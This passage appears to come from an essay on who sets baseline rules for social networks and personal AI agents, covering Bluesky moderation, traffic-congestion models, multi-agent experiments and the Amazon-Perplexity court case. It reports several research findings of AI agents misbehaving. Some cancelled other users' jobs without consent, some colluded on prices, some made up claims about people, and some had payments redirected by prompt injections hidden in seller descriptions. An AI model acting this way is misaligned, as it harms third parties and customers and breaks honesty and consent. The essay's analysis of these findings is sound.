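Companies usually set these rules themselves, and the main advantage is speed. Bluesky consulted its users before the October 2025 guidelines and received more than 14,000 submissions over six months. Even if each came from a different person, that is about one user in 3,000, and people who write to a company about its rules are unlikely to be typical. Bluesky also decided which submissions to follow. Jay Graber, then its chief executive, told critics that the network existed "so you could run your own moderation" (quoted in azhdarchid, *jay graber confuses the gas and brake pedals*). Her answer is fair when the complaint is about jokes, but it doesn't address posts that reveal where someone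 lives.

Laws have a stronger claim to authority where voters can replace the people who write them and independent courts hear appeals. Turkey's orders show what happens when those conditions are weak. But Mississippi's law shows that even an elected legislature can cut adults off from a service while trying to protect children. Laws also differ between countries, so a global network that relied on them would have no single baseline.

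Panels of users could decide the rules that the law leaves open. Elected members would answer to voters, but the most politically active users would probably dominate the elections. A panel chosen by lot would be more typical of users as a whole, and its members could hear evidence before deciding. Canada has tried this with its Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression, the subject of a chapter in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*.

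A randomly chosen panel can leave out the people a rule affects most. If a group makes up 5% of users, a panel of 40 has about a 13% chance of including none of its members (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). For a group of 1%, the chance is 67%. A panel couldn't review the 2.4 million removals Bluesky makes in a year, so it would have to write general rules and leave staff to decide individual cases, such as what counts as a joke. PMsky, a project described in ATProtocol.dev's *Tech Talk*, tries to open up those decisions by letting users vote on labels that others have applied.

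Competing hosts and apps would let people leave a baseline they dislike. The newsletter *Bluesky Report* noted in May 2025 that people could use the network without any of Bluesky's services if they found a separate host, relay, AppView and app. More providers have appeared since, including Eurosky and W Social in Europe. According to a TechCrunch report linked from Blacksky's blog, requests to move to Blacksky rose sharply when an attack disrupted Bluesky. People will evidently move for reliability, and some might move for better rules.

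Competition between hosts suits rules about taste, but it works badly for the harms that most need a common baseline. If one host removes Ana's address, the person who posted it can move to another. The remaining hosts can refuse to deal with that new host, but then they have to agree on when to do so, which means setting a common baseline again. The most sensible arrangement is probably a short list of legal prohibitions, a panel for disputed harms that people can't filter out, and competition for everything else, though someone would still have to decide which disputes go to the panel.

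### Personalised language models within bounds

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues proposed a similar division for language models in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023). Users could adapt a model to their own values and preferences within limits set at two higher levels. Governments or international bodies would set restrictions that nobody could remove, such as a ban on producing illegal material. The model's provider could then add its own restrictions and requirements.

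The levels correspond closely to Bluesky's. One user can have a blunt model and another a gentle one, just as one reader can see crude jokes and another can avoid them. But neither user can decide alone whether a model should help someone find a stranger's address. The proposal also shares Bluesky's weak point, because the middle level could stay small or grow until users controlled little more than the tone. How much that matters depends partly on how easily people can switch to a provider with different rules, and on whether the rule they want to escape protects somebody else.

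## Personal AI agents that each serve one user

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one user across services. It can negotiate a phone contract, book a table or post a reply, often without showing the user each step. According to CNA, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, the company's agent, within a month and a half.

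Much of the argument for choosing one's own ranker also applies to agents. A personal agent can learn what its user wants, and it needn't balance that against what an advertiser wants. But agents affect other people much more directly than rankers do.

### From reading to acting

A ranker changes what one person sees, though it can also affect others, for instance when authors notice what gets readers. An agent, however, acts on people who never chose it. If Ana's agent books the last table at a restaurant, Ben has to eat somewhere else, and switching to a different agent won't get him the table.

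Free choice looked ideal when each person's welfare was uᵢ(rᵢ), which depends only on that person's ranker. With agents, welfare becomes uᵢ(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), where aⱼ is what person *j*'s agent does. If Ana and Ben both want the same table, for example, Ana's welfare depends on what Ben's agent does as well as on what hers does.

The fifth premise, that a choice mainly affects the chooser, is much weaker for agents than for feeds. Whether one person's feed harms others is an open question, but an agent that books, buys and posts routinely affects other people. Some of an agent's work, such as summarising its user's own documents, still mainly affects the user.

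### Two roads into town

Agents can make everyone worse off even if each one serves its user perfectly. The economist Arthur Pigou described such a case in 1920. Suppose two roads lead into town. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 6 minutes if a tenth of them use it and 60 if all of them do.

Suppose 1,000 drivers each ask an agent for the fastest route. As long as anyone is on the wide road, the narrow one takes less than 60 minutes, so every faithful agent picks the narrow one. All 1,000 drivers then need 60 minutes. If *x* is the share of drivers on the narrow road, the average time is

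60x² + 60(1 − x)

This is lowest when *x* is one half. Half the drivers then need 60 minutes and half need 30, for an average of 45. Nobody is slower than before, and 500 people save half an hour.

Faithful agents won't keep to this split, because a driver on the wide road can save almost 30 minutes by switching to the narrow one. The switch delays each of the 500 drivers already there by 3.6 seconds, or 30 minutes in total. Each further driver who switches saves less time and adds more to the others' total delay.

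Better software can even cause the problem. Suppose half the drivers used to take the wide road out of habit, which happened to split traffic ideally. Once agents start checking the route for them, these drivers move to the narrow road too. Their trip still takes 60 minutes, but everyone else's now takes 60 instead of 30. Before the agents, the same kind of inertia that keeps people on default feeds had kept the narrow road fast.

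### One agent each or one for everybody

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested how well current agents share scarce resources. They ran up to five models on 77 scenarios, usually 20 times each. In some runs a single agent, the coordinator, received every user's request. In others each user had a separate agent, either with or without a way to message the other agents. There were four settings:

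- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget for AI computing that can't cover all their jobs. In one scenario, four of them want 288 million tokens (the units of text a model writes) from a budget of 100 million. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the best achievable.
- Four programmers each want a bug fix in the next release of a shared program, but there isn't time to test all the fixes. The score is again the value of what gets done, compared with the best feasible plan.
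- Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. An agent succeeds if its patient gets an appointment in time and the routine patient who had to make room gets a new one.
- Between 4 and 16 people share a food order or a booking. One of them makes a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule, and the measure is whether the final order honours it.

The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order, with messages allowed.

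| Setting | One agent per user | One agent for everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% |
| Software release | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5%, 65.3% | 84.3%, 74.2% |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents. When separate agents couldn't send messages, their scores on the computing budget fell to 7% and 2%, and they rarely honoured the request in group orders.

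The reasons differed between settings. On the computing budget, many agents never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share that ever did fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In group orders, messages often arrived too late. Someone had sent the request to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of runs, but that agent had the message when it ordered in only 47% to 67%. At the clinic, agents often had the facts they needed but offered a waiting list or a later date instead of moving a routine appointment. Direct messages between agents didn't always help there. Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81% of cases without them and about 70% with them.

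On the computing budget, the GPT and Qwen models also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. The total value of the work was usually higher in runs with such interference than in other runs of the same scenario, which is a good reason not to judge these systems by the total alone. The comparison between companies' models calls for some caution, because a Claude model judged whether the agents had consent and the research came out of an Anthropic fellowship.

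Many agents here did their jobs badly, so these failures are mostly unlike the traffic jam, which happens even when every agent does its job perfectly. The coordinator also had everyone's requests in one place, so the comparison measures the harm from scattered information as well as the harm from agents serving different users.

Separate agents could also do as well as a shared one. After the researchers told the clinic agents not to put off urgent patients, to act on information from relatives and to book before ending the call, success rose to 95.3% and 91.8%, above the coordinator's. In the software setting, agents that knew the release manager's priorities and cut the last fix reached 97%. *Worse Together* is therefore weak evidence that personal agents must do worse than a shared one. But the agents improved partly because somebody had decided what mattered most for the group, which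 they could not have learned from any individual user's request.

### Agents that think alike

Agents built on the same model often make the same choice in situations where people would usually make different ones. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of a project the same name. In another, agents competing for a limited job queue flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

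One way to keep agents from all making the same choice is to give each a different number in its instructions. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a test in which groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs. Groups using a model called Sol completed an average of 6.00 jobs with no number, 5.12 when all nine agents got the same number, and 7.25 when each got a different one. Gemini groups improved by a similar amount, but Haiku agents all made the same choice whatever number they had.

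This could work well where agents only need to avoid getting in each other's way. It would probably fail on the two roads, because an agent assigned to the wide road by its number could still save its user half an hour by taking the other road.

### Buying and selling

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 businesses. The project came from Microsoft. Customers wanted things like a plate of flautas at a restaurant with live music, and each one's gain was

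value × fit − price

Fit was 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise. Value was twice the items' average price, so a customer who paid the average price for something suitable gained as much as the business received.

Agents using GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gain for customers when they were given the three best-matching businesses. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, but still better than a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without checking whether it has live music. Lengthening the list of results from 3 to 100 cut customers' gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time, so businesses in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving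 their food.

Some businesses in the experiment claimed false awards or hid commands to the agents in their descriptions. These tricks almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they did work on GPT-4o and two small open models. Hidden commands often led those models to send all their payments to the cheating business. Models have improved a lot since 2025, so the best current agents are probably harder to fool, but people who use cheap or old agents may still lose money this way.

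Bansal and colleagues didn't set strong agents against weak ones, so their results don't show that people with strong agents gain at the expense of people with weak ones. Whether they do probably depends on what the strong agent is good at. If Ana's agent finds a restaurant that suits her better and has plenty of room, Ben loses nothing. If it is better at haggling, she gains at someone else's expense. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for a bicycle and the seller would accept $60. At $80, they share the $40 gain equally. A better agent that gets the price down to $70 moves $10 from the seller to the buyer without increasing the total gain. If the seller then gets an equally good agent, the price returns to $80, and both have paid for an upgrade.

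Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues note in *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on AI agents, that the best human agents can charge a lot in such contests. An AI agent's price might also rise with the stakes if more computing power improves its performance. They expect the benefits of extra computing power to shrink eventually, which would narrow the gap between rich and poor users' agents.

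Sellers' agents can also cooperate at buyers' expense. Anthropic's researchers had between three and eight agents compete on price, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents that had a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Every agent served its owner well, but in a real market customers would have paid higher prices as a result.

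### Bargaining instead of rules

Being able to negotiate with little effort made that collusion easy, but it is also the basis of an ambitious argument for personal agents. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were easy enough, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict by a private deal. Such deals usually don't happen because of transaction costs, the trouble and expense of finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that AI agents could reduce these costs enough for people to settle many conflicts themselves that now need a general rule. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

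Such a deal could solve the traffic problem. Suppose every driver values an hour at $20, and each of the 500 drivers on the narrow road pays $5 to one on the wide road. A narrow-road driver spends 30 minutes, worth $10, and pays $5. A wide-road driver spends 60 minutes, worth $20, and receives $5. Each driver's net cost is $15, equivalent to 45 minutes, so everyone is better off than in the jam. Without agents, arranging this every morning would cost far more than it saved.

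Agents can also base their deals on information that a general rule can't take into account. In one of Krier's examples, a delivery company's agent sees that a family on the route has a child with asthma and wants a high price for diesel fumes. The company can pay or send the truck another way. For a neighbour in labour on her way to hospital, the other agents can drop the price to nothing, whereas a traffic ban would treat her trip like any other. Krier also imagines the agents of 10,000 people near a factory instantly forming a coalition and naming one price for its pollution, which residents of a poor district could hardly organise today.

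This is a serious objection to the view that effects on others always require a rule for everybody. It also applies to feeds, since all three people in the heated-feed game would end up on the calm feed if their agents could make a binding deal at no cost.

Shahidi and colleagues agree that agents could greatly lower transaction costs, but point out that some of those costs were useful. Writing a tailored job application once took an evening, so employers got fewer of them. If agents write them for almost nothing, employers may get so many that finding the right candidate becomes harder.

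### What the deals require

Agents can only bargain once it is clear who holds which rights. The truck's owner has to pay residents if they have a right to clean air, but residents have to pay the owner to keep the truck away if the owner has a right to use the road. Krier accepts that the choice of starting rights affects who ends up richer and which deals people can afford. He would start with the rights in existing law and leave changes to democratic politics. That seems sensible, but it means the public has to settle part of the conflict together before the agents start bargaining.

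The parties also have to be honest about what they want, but agents can often get a better deal for their users by exaggerating. Krier suggests that homeowners facing a developer form a club. Each owner privately enters the lowest price they would accept, the club makes the developer one offer, and everyone gets the same amount. He argues that owners would then have no reason to overstate their price.

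This isn't quite right if every owner has to agree, because one owner can gain by exaggerating. Suppose nine owners would accept $4,000 each, a tenth would accept $6,000, and the developer would pay up to $10,000 each. If all the owners are honest, the common price has to be at least $6,000. If the tenth owner enters $9,000 instead, everyone gets at least $9,000 and the deal still goes through. The developer could remove the temptation by making a single offer, say $7,000, that doesn't depend on what the owners enter. But if the tenth owner's true minimum were $8,000, that offer would fail even though the developer would have paid enough. Krier's further safeguard is a fee based on the price each owner claims, which would make it expensive to exaggerate for long.

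Agents can also make things up, which makes it hard for a negotiation between them to reveal what people want. In the group orders in *Worse Together*, more than half the runs with Claude models included at least one claim about a person that the agent had no basis for.

Even an honest deal is of little use if people can break it. A driver who takes the narrow road without paying still arrives in 30 minutes, so the traffic deal needs a gate or a camera. Krier proposes holding payments in escrow and using reputation systems, with courts as the last resort. This should work well for money, but it is harder to verify that someone has kept a secret. Anthropic's researchers observe that agents today have no reputation to lose and can't appeal to a court. In one of their experiments, agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma all stopped cooperating at the same moment, even though they could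 talk to each other.

Unequal bargaining power is the most difficult condition. Krier would give poorer people vouchers for good agents, much as the state pays for public defenders. Vouchers could make the agents equally good, but their users would still have unequal wealth. If Ben needs cash this week, he may sell his quiet evenings for $10 to a rich neighbour who wants to throw a party, even though the quiet matters more to Ben than the party does to the neighbour. Even if Ben's agent negotiated faithfully, the price would reflect his need for rent money more than how much the noise bothers him.

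Krier therefore wants equal votes to decide some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, and money to decide others, such as delivery routes. He also wants the law to set limits that no agent may bargain away. Providers would set their rules within those limits, and agents would follow users' wishes within both, much like personalisation within bounds. Someone still has to decide which questions go to a vote and which go to the market. With votes and legal limits added, the Coasean argument is a good case for letting agents handle small, frequent conflicts under rules that people have made together.

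### Whether a website has to let an agent in

A dispute is starting over whether a company may keep people's agents off its website, which matters for feeds as well as shops. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to act as filters that read what a platform offers and pass on only what their users want. Such an agent would be middleware that needs no special connection to the platform, because it could open the site as its user does. It could also search for more posts, unlike a browser extension that reorders one batch. The platform would have a strong reason to keep the agent out, because it would lose the chance to show the user advertisements.

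Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. The platform's own agent can use internal data and may work better there, but it may also steer people toward what the company wants to sell. By this definition, Muse is a bring-your-own agent on Amazon but would be a bowling-shoe agent on Facebook. (One of the chapter's five authors works for Amazon.)

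Perplexity, an AI company, offers an agent that shops on Amazon for its users. Amazon sued, and in March 2026 a court temporarily barred the agent from the site (PYMNTS, *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*, 2026). The federal appeals court for the western states lifted the ban on 4 August. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer-hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). In their view, the user is the one who accesses the site (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

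Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" and asked the full appeals court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon also blocked Muse from its store (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The case was still open at that point, and the appeals court had ruled only on the temporary ban.

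The ruling is encouraging for people who want to use their own software on large platforms, since Facebook once used the main hacking law to defeat Power.com. The same reasoning might help someone whose agent reads Facebook for them. But a company that can't get a court to ban an agent can still try to block it, as Amazon did with Muse, and the ruling does not appear to oblige sites to cooperate. Sites may also fairly complain about cost, because agents load far more pages than people do. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, lets them charge automated visitors for each page. If such charges become common, the dispute may become about price.

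### Making agents count other people

Protocols are probably the easiest remedy for poor coordination. Google has launched one for agents to talk to each other and another for payments. A protocol could also stop an agent from checking out until it has read its messages. Paliskara and colleagues tested this rule by rerunning failed group orders. With the rule, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of reruns and Sonnet 5 in 62%, compared with 46% and 30% without it. Protocols do little about conflicting interests, though. Even with perfect information, the drivers' agents could still all take the narrow road.

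Developers could instead build concern for other people into every agent. Suppose an agent counts a minute of delay to anyone else as *w* minutes of its own user's time. One more car on the narrow road saves its driver 60 − 60x minutes and costs the others 60x in total. The agent therefore takes the narrow road only if

60 − 60x > w × 60x

Traffic settles where the two sides are equal, at x = 1/(1 + *w*). Everyone takes the narrow road when *w* is 0, and half do when *w* is 1, which gives the ideal average of 45 minutes. When *w* is ½, two thirds take it and the average is about 47 minutes, so agents can prevent most of the waste without giving other drivers' time as much weight as their own user's.

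Selfish agents can easily exploit considerate ones. Suppose 40% of drivers switch to selfish agents, with *w* at 0, and the other 60% keep considerate ones, with *w* at 1. All the selfish agents take the narrow road, and the considerate ones stop taking it once it carries half the traffic. The average trip still takes 45 minutes, but drivers with selfish agents need 30 minutes and drivers with considerate ones need 55 on average. A company that sold selfish agents would soon find customers. The norm therefore has to bind every provider, which makes it a baseline constraint, and whoever sets *w* decides for everyone how much other people's time should count.

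A mediator could hear from all the agents and then propose or impose a plan. Paliskara and colleagues tested this on the computing budget by adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own. With four or eight users, Claude teams did even better than the coordinator when the lead was told to rank jobs by value, and each user still had a separate agent. On the road, a mediator could give each driver the narrow road every other day, so that everyone averaged 45 minutes without paying anybody. But taking turns, ranking trips by importance and selling places to the highest bidder would give the road to different people. The drivers would have to agree on a method, or somebody would have to choose one for them.

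Some agents ask for a mediator. Anthropic's researchers told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. At first the agents treated each other as saboteurs and undid each other's work. With older models, the conflict often ended by force or never ended, while 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. This request was sensible because the program could have only one language and none of the agents had the authority to pick it.

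Liability would make someone pay for the harm an agent does. Shahidi and colleagues note that people still disagree about whether this should be the user who delegated the decision or the company that built the agent. A 2024 European directive extends liability for defective products to software, including later updates. Making developers liable would give them a reason to test how their agents treat strangers, which users can't easily do. Liability suits harms that are large and easy to trace, such as an agent wrongly cancelling someone's operation.

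It works badly for the traffic jam, because nobody will sue over 3.6 seconds. A toll works better. If time is worth $20 an hour, a $10 toll on the narrow road produces the even split, and sharing the revenue gives every driver $5 back. Each driver's total cost is again $15, without any bargaining. But if some drivers earn much less than others, they will mostly take the wide road, and whoever sets the toll has to decide whether $5 is enough compensation for their extra half hour.
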